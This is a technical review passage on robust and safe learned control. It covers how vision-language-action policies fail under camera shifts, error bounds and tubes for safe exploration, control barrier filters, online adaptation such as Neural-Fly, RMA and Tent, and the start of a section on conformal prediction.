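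The choice of data can matter more than the amount. Xiao and colleagues collected demonstrations for scenarios in which all 12 models had failed, added variations and fine-tuned π0.5 on them. Its success rate on other such scenarios rose by 72 points. When four conditions changed at once, a similar procedure raised the model's robustness score by 32 points. Training on the larger LIBERO-Plus dataset, which changes one condition at a time, raised it by 11. The test sets were small, with 6 and 11 scenarios.

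Other failures seem to come from shortcuts, in which the model relies on a cue that accompanied the right motion in training. Zhou and colleagues found that when they moved the object, models still reached for its usual place, and when they removed it, models even closed the gripper on empty air. The models also made nearly the same motion when the instruction was a string of random letters.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a model chooses its task from the viewpoint instead of the instruction. In training, one group of tasks was always seen from the left and another from the right. When the researchers swapped the views, an ordinary model never completed the task it was told to do. In 73% of trials, it did a task that had been paired with that view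 in training, so it could still act from that viewpoint but chose the wrong task.

Their remedy is to train the policy to predict features of the near future that stay the same when the viewpoint, background or image quality changes. With swapped views, success rose to 58%, and the share of trials in which the policy did the wrong task fell to 5%. On the visual changes in LIBERO-Plus, the method averaged 69.1%, compared with 38.2% for an ordinary policy trained on the same augmented data, so broader data alone did not remove the problem. However, the method succeeded in only 70% of trials with new backgrounds, while a version of OpenVLA-OFT without it reached 94%.

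*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also found that training on varied camera views was not enough. Its method pairs two images of the same physical state from different cameras and penalises the policy for predicting different motions for them. This worked better than ordinary training on varied views, and the benefit depended on correct pairing.

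There is also good evidence that some policies still have the skill they need but get the locations of objects wrong. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted π0.5 by fitting only a scale and an offset for each of its visual features, about 4,000 parameters in total, using one demonstration per task. Success from new viewpoints rose from 48.5% to 87.1%, which would be hard to explain if the policy had never learned the necessary motions.

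*HOMEWARD* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used exact geometry from the simulator to redraw each image as the original camera would have seen it, then gave it to an unchanged OpenVLA-OFT. On one group of tasks, success under the largest camera shifts rose from 35.5% to 82.9%. Without the redrawn images, the policy had started its motions within 1 to 4 degrees of the right direction but misjudged their length by 17% to 28%.

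A real robot does not have the exact geometry of its scene. When Lyu and colleagues estimated it with a standard vision model, success over all camera shifts on those tasks fell from 79.7% to 72.8%, because the moving arm appeared in scattered pieces in the redrawn images. The robot's joint sensors measure the arm's position, so they drew the arm from those measurements and used the vision model only for the rest of the scene. Success rose to 91.4% without any retraining or any calibration of the moved camera.

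So the evidence for a repairable mismatch is strong for camera shifts. *CoRe-VLA* (2026) found in five tasks that these shifts also reduce success on real robots. Redrawing the image can't supply a motion that the policy hasn't learned, and a displaced object or a new starting pose may require one. *One View, One Action* (2026) reports progress on starting poses, with its model averaging 56.7% success compared with 30.0% for π0.5, but it tested only three tasks with five trials per configuration. Demonstrations can't cover every pose either, because a policy's small errors carry it into states that no demonstrator visited.

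## From a bound on prediction error to a safe trajectory

A robot can enter unfamiliar states safely if engineers can bound its model's error there and how far that error can push it off course. Liu and colleagues connect the two bounds in a method for safe exploration, in which a robot collects its own training data without leaving the safe set. Their drone starts with slow landings, learns from them, and attempts a faster one only if the largest error it allows for would not cause a crash.

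### Known physics and a learned remainder

The method splits the equation of motion into known terms and an unknown one:

M·a + C·v + G = B·u + d.

Here a is the acceleration, v is the velocity and M is the inertia. C covers forces that depend on speed in a rotating or jointed machine, G is gravity, and B converts the command u into forces. The residual dynamics d contain everything else, such as wind or ground effect. Learning d alone should take less data than learning the whole motion.

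The controller combines its two tracking errors into one signal,

s = velocity error + Λ · position error.

Its command supplies the force that the known physics require, subtracts the predicted residual d̂, and adds a correction −K·s. Putting this command into the equation of motion cancels the known terms and leaves

M · ds/dt + (C + K) · s = d − d̂.

Only the prediction error d − d̂ now drives s away from zero. The cancellation requires actuators that can deliver the commanded force in every direction of motion, so it fails when a motor reaches its limit.

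### The learning bound

Liu and colleagues estimate d with the robust regression described earlier, whose predicted standard deviation grows where training data are rare. The target distribution is the distribution of states along a proposed trajectory. With probability at least 1 − δ, their bound is

average of (d − d̂)² on the target ≤ W · [V + η + 4D·ℛ + 3D²·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))].

V limits the predictor's average variance on the training data, and η is how far the adversary may deviate from the training statistics. D is the largest difference between the outputs of any two models in the class. The Rademacher complexity ℛ measures how well the class can fit random noise. The last term accounts for the sampling error from n examples.

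The factor W, which multiplies everything else, is the largest ratio of target density to training density. If the drone spent 5% of its training time in a range of speeds where the new landing would spend 50%, W is at least 10. The method explores in small steps to keep W small, proposing trajectories close to those the drone has already flown.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose V = 0.02, η = 0.01, D = 2, ℛ = 0.01, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The bracket is then about 0.63, of which 0.52 is sampling error, and the root-mean-square error is at most 0.79 for W = 1 and 2.5 for W = 10. If the true residual also lies within the models' range of width 2, no error can exceed 2, so the bound for W = 10 is useless.

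Because a controller needs a limit on the largest error and not just on the average, Liu and colleagues give a second bound. If the true residual changes by at most L per unit of distance and the learned one by at most L̂, the error at a distance r from the training data is at most

√V + √η + (L + L̂)·r.

This limit stays finite even where there are no training data and W is infinite. However, L is an assumption about the true physics where nobody has measured it.

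The proofs of both bounds also have a gap. They replace (d − d̂)² with |d² − d̂²|, which can be smaller when the prediction has the wrong sign. For a true force of 0.5 and a prediction of −0.5, the first expression is 1 and the second is 0. The formulas are still a useful guide to what makes errors large, but I would not use them to certify that a flight is safe.

### The tracking bound

The next step, from prediction error to tracking error, is better justified. Consider a pendulum with inertia 1, K = 4 and Λ = 2, whose model error never exceeds ε_m. It follows ds/dt = −4s + (d − d̂), so s settles to at most ε_m/4, where the correction 4s balances the largest possible model error. The angle error then settles to at most half this bound, ε_m/8. The velocity error equals s minus twice the angle error, so it settles to at most ε_m/4 + ε_m/4 = ε_m/2.

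Together, the angle and velocity errors converge to a ball of radius γ·ε_m, with γ = √((1/8)² + (1/2)²) ≈ 0.52. For machines with several joints, the general formula is

γ = λ_max(M) / [λ_min(K) · λ_min(M)] · √{ [1/λ_min(Λ)]² + [1 + λ_max(Λ)/λ_min(Λ)]² },

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of each matrix. For a single joint they are simply the numbers themselves.

Moving the ball along the planned trajectory traces out a tube that contains the actual trajectory. Suppose the pendulum must stay within 1.5 radians of upright and the planned swing is A·sin(t). Then the amplitude A can be at most 1.5 minus the tube's radius.

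| Largest model error ε_m | Radius of full tube | Largest safe amplitude | Bound on angle error alone | Largest safe amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 1.24 | 0.06 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.06 | none | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The full tube is wider than necessary here, because most of its radius comes from velocity errors and the safety limit applies only to the angle. Liu and colleagues derive the angle bound as a step in their proof, but their algorithm uses the full radius. Doubling K would halve the tube, but it would also require larger commands and increase sensitivity to sensor noise.

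The bound is asymptotic, so it does not cover the start of the motion. Suppose the pendulum is at rest and upright (angle zero) when the plan A·sin(t) begins with A = 1. The initial velocity error is then 1, nearly four times the radius of the tube for ε_m = 0.5. The initial part of s decays as e^(−4t), falling to 14% after half a second, and the angle error it causes fades more slowly. Engineers must therefore start the machine on the planned trajectory or widen the tube at the beginning.

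ε_m must be the largest error over all states the machine might visit, including every state in the tube, but the tube's width depends on ε_m. One way to avoid this circularity is to fix a region first, bound the error throughout it, and check that the tube stays inside. The published algorithm uses only states on the planned trajectory.

### Choosing the next trajectory

The algorithm starts with a finite pool of candidate trajectories. In each round it predicts the residual along every candidate, computes the tubes and discards any candidate whose tube leaves the safe set. The machine then follows the remaining trajectory that best meets the objective, for example the fastest landing, and this provides new data for retraining the model.

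Liu and colleagues found their learning bound hard to evaluate, so their algorithm sets ε_m to β times the largest predicted standard deviation along the trajectory. This makes the method practical but weakens the guarantee, which then requires the true residual to behave like a draw from the predicted Gaussian. They used β = 0.5 for the pendulum and β = 1 for the drone. Even if the Gaussian is exactly right, an error stays within half a standard deviation only 38% of the time, and within one standard deviation 68% of the time. Covering 95% of errors at a single state requires β ≈ 2, which would make the pendulum's tube four times as wide.

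The replacement also makes safety depend on the designer's initial guess, the baseline distribution. Far from the training data, the predicted standard deviation equals the baseline's. The pendulum's baseline had a variance of 0.5, so ε_m was 0.35 in those regions, regardless of wind strength. A wind torque of 1 in an unexplored state would be nearly three times the assumed limit.

In the simulated pendulum task, the wind followed a quadratic drag law and the goal was to track sin(t). The algorithm began with small swings and moved on to larger ones without leaving the safe set, while the tracking error fell from round to round.

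In the landing task, the drone descended from 1.5 m and had to touch down at less than 1 m/s. A neural network trained on real flights simulated the ground effect. The algorithm again chose increasingly fast trajectories and stayed safe. It reached shorter landing times than versions that used Gaussian processes with two kernels.

These results show that the loop can work but are weak evidence for the guarantee. Both tasks were simulations with hand-picked values of β, and a few safe runs cannot establish a low probability of failure. The landing comparison may also favour the robust method, because that method learned with a neural network and the simulated truth was also a neural network.

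### Gaussian processes

Most earlier work on safe exploration used Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which a kernel k(x, x′) states how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. Given measurements z at some inputs, the prediction at a new input has mean and variance

μ = k*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹z and σ² = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k*.

In these formulas, K contains the kernel values between training inputs, k* contains those between the new input and each training input, and σₙ² is the noise variance. Much as above, during safe learning the system tries only actions that are safe for every residual between μ − βσ and μ + βσ. Each measurement reduces σ at nearby inputs, which usually makes more actions permissible.

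The kernel determines how fast uncertainty grows with distance from the data. With the common kernel exp(−distance²/(2ℓ²)) and one noiseless measurement, the standard deviation one unit away from the measurement is 0.80 for a length scale ℓ of 1, but only 0.10 for ℓ = 10. If the residual varies over distances of about 1, the model with ℓ = 10 is badly overconfident. Liu and colleagues found the kernel's settings hard to tune, especially for forces in several directions.

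Gaussian processes have a formal error bound, but it too is hard to use. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, state that the error is at most βσ everywhere with probability 1 − δ if

β = √(2η² + 300κ·ln³((N + 1)/δ)).

Here η limits how irregular the true function may be, as measured by the kernel, and κ measures how informative N + 1 data points can be. With N = 189, δ = 0.05 and κ = 1, β is at least 410. Practical controllers normally use a far smaller value, so, like Liu and colleagues' algorithm, they give up the proof. The robust method can use neural networks and needs less computation to make predictions, but a Gaussian process is often a sensible choice when there are few inputs and engineers know roughly how smooth the residual is.

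### Planning with a stated risk

A tube must contain every permitted error. Chance-constrained planning instead lets the designer state an acceptable probability of failure. Nakka, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems*, combined it with robust regression. Their planner propagates the model's uncertainty to obtain a mean μ_x and covariance Σ_x of the state at each time. To keep aᵀx + b ≤ 0 with probability at least 1 − ε, it requires

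aᵀμ_x + b + √((1 − ε)/ε) · √(aᵀΣ_x a) ≤ 0.

This holds for every distribution with that mean and covariance, so it is a form of DRO. For ε = 0.05, the planned position must be at least 4.4 standard deviations from a wall, compared with 1.6 if engineers assume the distribution is Gaussian. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, those margins are 44 cm and 16 cm.

The objective also rewards trajectories where the model's predictions are uncertain, since they provide more information. Nakka and colleagues tested this on a simulated spacecraft robot with unknown friction, planning for a 5% risk of collision. They ran each kind of trajectory 1,000 times per round without a safety filter.

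| Trajectory | Collisions in first round | Collisions after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Planned with the original model | 69.9% | 56.3% |
| Planned for low fuel use | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| Planned for information | 22.7% | 10.7% |

The risk of collision on the informative trajectories remained well above the planned level even after 15 rounds. Nakka and colleagues attribute such collisions to errors in the learned model and to thrusters that reached their limits. The constraint also applies at each moment separately, so the risk over a whole trajectory can exceed 5%. They therefore added a filter based on a control barrier function, which corrected the commands during the motion to steer the robot away from the obstacles.

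### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(x) is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u + d(x). If the model is exact, it is enough that h never falls faster than αh, for some α > 0, because the permitted rate of decline then shrinks to zero at the boundary. If the model is wrong by at most e, the worst error points directly against the gradient ∇h and lowers the rate of change of h by ‖∇h‖·e. The condition becomes

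∇h · (f + g·u + d̂) + αh ≥ ‖∇h‖ · e.

A safety filter applies the permitted command closest to the main controller's command. For example, if a robot commands its speed directly and is h metres from a wall, with α = 1 per second and e = 0.5 m/s, it may approach at no more than h − 0.5 m/s. It therefore slows to 1.5 m/s when it is 2 m from the wall and stops half a metre short. If e doubles, it stops a metre short.

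The value of e must be obtained separately. *Certifiable Robot Control under Uncertainty* (Long, 2025) derives a more general form of the condition that also covers errors in h and its gradient, but it takes the error bounds as given. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani et al., 2026) uses conformal prediction to compute e from recent errors, with a target coverage of only 60% in its simulations.

Long's experiments illustrate the drawback of the extra margin, although the errors in them came from a noisy laser scanner and not from the dynamics. At the highest noise level, an ordinary filter completed 37% of runs and the robust one completed all of them. The robust filter also kept farther from obstacles, which took it farther from the planned path. In one simulated environment with moderate noise, the greatest distance between the planned and actual paths rose from 0.40 with the ordinary filter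 to 0.57 with the robust one.

Castañeda and colleagues replaced the fixed margin in the same condition with the Gaussian-process bound, βσ. They tested it on a simulated cruise controller that had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. The controlled car was twice as heavy as the model assumed, and a filter that relied on the model broke the limit after about seven seconds. After seven learning runs, the new controller kept the required distance and performed almost as well as one that knew the true dynamics. However, its first training data came from the run that broke the limit, so the learning process was not safe throughout.

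### When no command satisfies the condition

A larger error bound leaves fewer permissible commands, and eventually there may be none. This happens when

max over permitted u of ∇h·g·u < ‖∇h‖·e − αh − ∇h·(f + d̂).

If each actuator has its own limits, the maximum is easy to find by setting every actuator to the limit that raises h most. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, use this maximum to tell whether no command can satisfy the condition or the numerical solver has merely failed. Suppose the robot near the wall can retreat at no more than 0.3 m/s. With e = 0.5 m/s, no command satisfies the condition within 0.2 m of the wall. The robot would normally stop before that point, but a sudden rise in e could leave it with no command that satisfies the condition.

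Autenrieb and colleagues also warn that a condition that can be met now may be impossible to meet later. For example, a car's brakes change its speed v directly but its distance h to an obstacle only indirectly, so ∇h·g is zero. High-order barrier functions, which Pan and colleagues use, solve this by applying the condition repeatedly. With α = 1 per second and an exact model, applying it twice requires a braking rate of at least 2v − h, in units of metres and seconds.

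When the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 32 m from the obstacle, the condition requires it to brake at 8 m/s². If that is its maximum, the car can just satisfy the condition. After half a second of full braking, its speed is 16 m/s and the distance is 23 m, so the condition requires 9 m/s², which the brakes can't provide. Full braking would still stop the car after 25 m in total, with 7 m to spare, so the lack of a permissible command does not mean that a crash is inevitable. The filter therefore needs a fallback for such cases, such as full braking. If the braking had been uncertain by 1 m/s², the car could not have satisfied the condition even at the start.

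Uncertainty about a command's effect is harder to handle, because a stronger command also increases the possible error. Suppose one unit of braking raises the rate of change of h by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With β = 2, the worst case is still a gain of 0.4 per unit, so a strong enough command works if the brakes have no limit. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the worst case is a loss of 0.2 per unit, and braking harder may not help. Castañeda and colleagues proved that, if commands are unlimited, a permissible command exists whenever the average effect grows faster than the uncertainty as the command increases in at least one direction. *Safe Event-triggered Gaussian Process Learning for Barrier-Constrained Control* (2024) similarly requires that the error in a command's effect not dominate the predicted effect.

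Some methods avoid the problem by assumption. For example, *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (2023) assumes that commands exist that satisfy the true condition with a margin. *Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) instead uses new data to keep a safe command available. Its controller monitors the direction in which a command would most reliably restore safety. Before uncertainty about the effect of such a command becomes dominant, the controller applies a command in that direction and adds the result to its training data. This exploration reduces performance somewhat, but it provides the necessary measurements while the machine can still act on them.

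## Adapting the model while it runs

A model that keeps learning during operation can correct errors that nobody foresaw in training. How well this works depends on whether the system can later determine what it should have predicted. A drone that predicts a force can measure its acceleration a moment later and calculate the force that actually acted on it. An image classifier in use usually doesn't receive the correct label, so it can adapt using only its inputs and its own predictions.

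### Features learned on the ground, coefficients learned in the air

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, built a drone controller that learns from the forces it mispredicts. It models the residual force as

f ≈ φ(x) · a,

where the neural network φ computes features from the drone's state x, and a is a list of 12 coefficients that depend on the wind. The network stays fixed in flight, and only the coefficients change.

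The drone collected 36,000 training measurements by flying random trajectories for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from 0 to 6.1 m/s. Each training step uses two batches of data from the same wind. Least squares finds the coefficients that best fit the first batch, and the algorithm then adjusts the network so that those coefficients also fit the second. The network therefore learns features that allow quick adaptation from little data.

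A drone leans into the wind, so its tilt indicates the wind speed. The network could use the tilt to recognise the six training winds and memorise the forces in each, which would not help in a new wind. To prevent this, O'Connell and colleagues used adversarial feature alignment, with winds in place of hospitals, so that a second network could not predict the wind from the features. Alignment harms prediction less here because the coefficients supply the information about the wind that the features lose.

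Training also uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the network can enlarge the difference between two inputs. Together, the per-layer limits cap how fast the predicted force can change with the drone's state, even in states without training data.

In flight, the controller uses the control law from the previous section, with φâ as the predicted residual force, where â is its current estimate of the coefficients. It updates this estimate from the measured residual force y and the combined tracking error s:

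dâ/dt = −λâ − PφᵀR⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀs.

The first term pulls the coefficients towards zero, so that they do not drift when the flight reveals little about them. The second reduces the prediction error, and the third reduces the tracking error. Control engineers call an update that uses both errors composite adaptation. R describes the noise in the measured force. The matrix P sets the step size and is larger for coefficients that are still uncertain. It follows the equation

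dP/dt = −2λP + Q − PφᵀR⁻¹φP,

where Q reflects how fast the designer expects the wind to change.

Suppose a 1 kg drone meets a steady wind force of 2 N, and the model has a single constant feature, φ = 1. Let K = 4, Λ = 2, λ = 0.1, R = 1 and Q = 1.2, so that P settles at 1. Without adaptation, the drone would stay 25 cm off its path. Adaptation reduces this to about 2 cm. The estimated force settles at 1.85 N rather than 2 N because the term −λâ pulls it toward zero. Once P has settled, the slowest part of the error halves about every half second.

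### Why a few linear coefficients permit a proof

To prove stability, one looks for a measure of total error that keeps falling until it is small. With one feature and one direction of motion, a suitable measure is

V = ½Ms² + ½ã²/P,

where ã = â − a is the error in the coefficient. That error produces a force error of φã, which contributes −sφã to the rate of change of V. The tracking term in the update contributes +sφã, so the two cancel exactly. The remaining terms make V fall, except for the effects of noise, imperfect features, the pull towards zero and changes in the wind.

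The cancellation works because the predicted force is linear in the coefficients being adapted. If the update changed every weight in the network, the force error would depend nonlinearly on the weight errors, and no such simple term could cancel it. Updating every weight would also be too slow for the control loop, whereas updating the coefficients took about 3 ms on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer.

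O'Connell and colleagues proved that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is at most the largest value over time of

C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖da/dt‖).

Here d is the part of the force that no choice of coefficients can fit, ε is the measurement noise, and da/dt is how fast the wind changes the coefficients. Unlike many older proofs of exponential stability, this one does not require a trajectory from which every coefficient can be continually determined. The theorem does not give the size of d in winds stronger than those in training, which can only be found from flights.

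### Results in the wind tunnel

In the tests, a 2.6 kg drone flew in front of a wall of 1,296 separately controlled fans. It flew six laps of a figure-eight, 2.5 m wide and 1.5 m tall, at 6.28 seconds per lap. The fastest steady wind was 12.1 m/s, twice the top speed in the training data. Another test varied the wind continuously.

The nonlinear baseline controller corrects for wind by slowly accumulating past tracking errors. The other two baselines, incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI) and L1 adaptive control, estimate the residual force directly from recent measurements. The table shows mean position errors in centimetres.

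| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly with constant features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly with another drone's features | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

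On average, Neural-Fly's error was 66% lower than the nonlinear controller's, 42% lower than L1 adaptive control's and 35% lower than INDI's. Its advantage over INDI shrank from 54% in still air to 14% in 12.1 m/s winds, so the learned features helped less far outside the training winds, but they still helped.

The version with constant features uses the same update law but learns nothing beforehand. It performed about as well as INDI, so most of Neural-Fly's gain over INDI came from the learned features. When a controller estimates the force directly, its estimate always lags slightly behind the actual force, and filtering out sensor noise increases the lag. Neural-Fly can predict how the force will change as the drone turns, even before its coefficients update.

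The features also transferred between aircraft. O'Connell and colleagues trained a second network on flights of a 1.4 kg drone and used it on the 2.6 kg one, which increased the mean error by only 0.5 to 1.1 cm. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and a gentle breeze, the original version had a mean error of 7.5 cm. None of the tests shows what happens when the motors reach their limits, and the proof does not cover that case either.

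### Inferring the conditions from recent motion

A policy can also adapt without changing its parameters, like the box-pushing robot that estimated a box's mass from its last push. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to a 12 kg four-legged robot in *RMA*, short for rapid motor adaptation. They trained a walking policy in simulation, where a second network compressed 17 quantities describing the true conditions, such as friction, payload and motor strength, into eight numbers that the policy used.

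A real robot has no access to its friction coefficient, so Kumar and colleagues trained a third network to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of states and commands. It learned from simulated walks in which the policy relied on the network's own imperfect estimates, so the training data included the stumbles those estimates caused. On the robot, the estimate updates ten times per second and the policy issues commands a hundred times per second.

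In simulation, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials with the adaptive policy, but in 52.1% with the policy's estimator turned off. A policy trained by domain randomisation alone succeeded in 62.4%. The adaptive policy reached 76.2% when given the true conditions, so relying on estimates lowered its success rate by only 2.7 percentage points. Estimating the 17 physical quantities directly worked worse, at 56.5%, probably because different combinations of them can have the same effect on the motion.

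The simulated test conditions went only slightly beyond the training range, with payloads of up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg. The real robot carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate, and it descended stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials although the simulator had no stairs. These results are encouraging, but they come from few trials (five per method indoors), and no theorem supports them. The policy can only choose among behaviours it learned in simulation, whereas Neural-Fly can cancel a force of unknown origin if its features can represent that force.

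In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*, Altawaitan and Atanasov (2026) instead adapt a network that predicts the drone's whole motion. They trained it in simulation and use it to plan half a second ahead. In flight, they adjust only the five strongest directions of each of its four weight matrices, using one 5 × 5 matrix per weight matrix. This gives 100 adjustable numbers, about 1% of the total. The update minimises forecast error over many steps, which suits a planner better than minimising one-step error.

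The researchers attached a payload that made a real drone 35% heavier. Adaptation reduced the position error by 21% on a figure-eight and 26% on a circle, compared with the same controller without adaptation. The drone took about seven seconds to return to its planned height, which is acceptable for a constant payload but slow for gusts. Because the adjustable numbers act inside the network, the forecast is not linear in them, and the cancellation in Neural-Fly's proof does not apply. The paper gives no stability proof, and the researchers added INDI to the controller for robustness in real flights.

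### Adapting without the right answers

A classifier that never sees the right labels needs another signal. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, used the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. Entropy is low when the model is confident. On corrupted images, confident predictions were more often right, and stronger corruption raised the entropy.

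Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers. Each layer subtracts a mean from every feature, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Fog or sensor noise changes the features' means and standard deviations, so Tent recalculates both from the current batch of images. It then takes one gradient step on the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the parameters, to lower the entropy of the network's predictions.

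That step makes the model's current predictions more confident. With two classes, predicted probability p and log-odds z, the slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z·p(1 − p), so lowering the entropy always moves z away from zero. The step can still correct mistakes because all images share the same scales and shifts. If most predictions are right, a change that makes them more confident may also move some of the wrong ones across the decision boundary.

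On small images with the most severe corruption, recalculating the means and spreads cut the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and the entropy step cut it to 14.3%. On ImageNet-C, a large set of corrupted photographs, Tent's error was 44.0%, compared with 47.4% for the best network trained for robustness. When a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, its error was already 71.3%, so most of the predictions Tent reinforced were wrong, and the error rose to 79.8%.

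Newer tests confirm both the gains and the risk. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested adaptation methods on 15 corruptions, each at five strengths. Tent raised average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, and recalculating the means and spreads alone raised it by 12.2. Each method did harm in six or seven of the 75 conditions. The harm occurred under mild changes, such as slight fog, where the original model was already at least 90% accurate.

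### How adaptation collapses

A model can minimise entropy by giving every image the same label with complete certainty. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed this collapse under severe noise, even in networks whose normalisation does not depend on the batch. They also identified small batches, mixtures of shifts and unbalanced classes as common conditions that make adaptation unstable.

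Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, explain the effect of small batches with a simple model. Two equally common classes have averages of −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier's threshold is 0. In use, every input shifts by δ, and adaptation moves the threshold to the average of a batch of n inputs. That average is noisy, so adapting helps only if the shift exceeds about √5/√n, which is 0.22 for a batch of 100 and 0.56 for a batch of 16. *CAMA* (2026) found that small batches are still a problem for models trained on images and text. With four images per batch, a correction for batch size raised accuracy by 7 points on a ten-class task and 21 points on a hundred-class one.

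Adaptation can go wrong when class frequencies change, even with unlimited data. In Jhawar and Wang's model, suppose the inputs' average rises from 0 to 1. If every input has shifted by 1, moving the threshold to 1 cuts the error from 8.0% to 2.3%. But the average would rise by the same amount if the inputs in each class stayed the same and the upper class grew to 75% of cases. Moving the threshold to 1 would then raise the error from 2.3% to 11.9%, because the best threshold has moved slightly in the opposite direction. An engineer cannot tell from the average alone which change has happened. Even the full set of images may not be enough, since Jhawar and Wang found that changing only their order of arrival could change which method was best.

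Small errors have time to reinforce each other when a model adapts over a long period. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptation methods on streams of 7.5 million images whose corruptions changed gradually. On the easiest streams, the original model was 34.1% accurate, while Tent's accuracy averaged 3.9%. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse, but their stream had 256 batches, compared with over 100,000 in *RDumb*, and a test that short is weak evidence about months of use.

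Press and colleagues restored the original model every 1,000 batches and then resumed adapting. This reached 49.3% and matched or beat every more elaborate method. But accuracy drops sharply after each reset, according to *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026). *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) therefore chooses when to reset and which parts of the network to reset. Niu and colleagues exclude uncertain images from the update, favour parameters around which the entropy changes little, and reset the model if its entropy becomes suspiciously low.

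Recalculating only the means and spreads is more limited but safer. It reached 42.6% on the same easy streams without collapsing, because it takes no gradient steps, so their errors could not build up. It still needs large, balanced batches. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) uses a few labeled images to decide for each batch whether to adapt or keep the unchanged model. The labels restore some of the feedback that a drone gets automatically.

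### A new model under an old certificate

Adaptation can also invalidate a safety guarantee, with or without feedback. The tubes and barrier conditions in the previous section depend on a limit on the error of a particular model. Suppose the true residual force on a drone at speed v is 0.1v² + 0.05 newtons and the certified model predicts 0.1v², so its error is always 0.05 N. If the drone adapts the coefficient of v² while flying at 1 m/s, the coefficient rises to 0.15, which fits every new measurement perfectly. At 10 m/s, the adapted model predicts 15 N when the true force is 10.05 N. The error is 4.95 N, 99 times the certified limit.

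Neural-Fly's theorem covers the controller and the update together, so it doesn't rely on an old certificate. But it bounds the tracking error only in the long run, so a planner cannot use it to bound the error just after a sudden change of speed. Liu and colleagues' exploration method recalculates its tubes after each round of learning, which is easier between flights than during one. Engineers can also leave the model fixed and adjust only its prediction regions.

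A monitor for the adapting model needs the same care. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of 96 future values, with a monitor that used the same errors as the adaptation. The monitor is guaranteed to keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 5% if every ordering of the errors is equally likely. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values, so their errors are strongly related and this condition fails. In a simulation with nothing to detect, the overlap alone raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 to 58 or 59 out of 60.

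The monitor could also miss real changes. The adapting model adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which its errors looked normal again, while the errors of an unadapted copy stayed high. Running such a copy alongside the adapting model therefore preserves evidence that conditions have changed. The copy may also give better forecasts, since it was more accurate in 29 of 30 comparisons when feedback arrived as late as it would in real use. A drone can measure a mispredicted force almost immediately, but a forecaster must wait 96 steps to see the whole outcome, and by then the correction may be out of date.

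## Prediction regions with guaranteed coverage, and planning with them

A prediction region is a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a stated probability, called its coverage. The tubes and barrier margins described earlier serve the same purpose, but their sizes depend on assumptions about the physics or about the distribution of errors. Conformal prediction sets the size from a predictor's past errors. It works with any predictor, but its one assumption about the data fails under distribution shift. Several methods restore a guarantee, but each either needs extra knowledge or gives a weaker one.

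### Ranking past errors

In split conformal prediction, engineers measure the predictor's error on examples that were not used for training. Suppose this gives 99 calibration errors for a predictor of pedestrians' positions. If these errors and the error on the next pedestrian are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely, the next error has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case, it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. A circle with that radius around the predicted position therefore contains the pedestrian with 90% probability.

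For N calibration errors and a permitted miss rate α, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the general rule. The radius is the k-th smallest error, with

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

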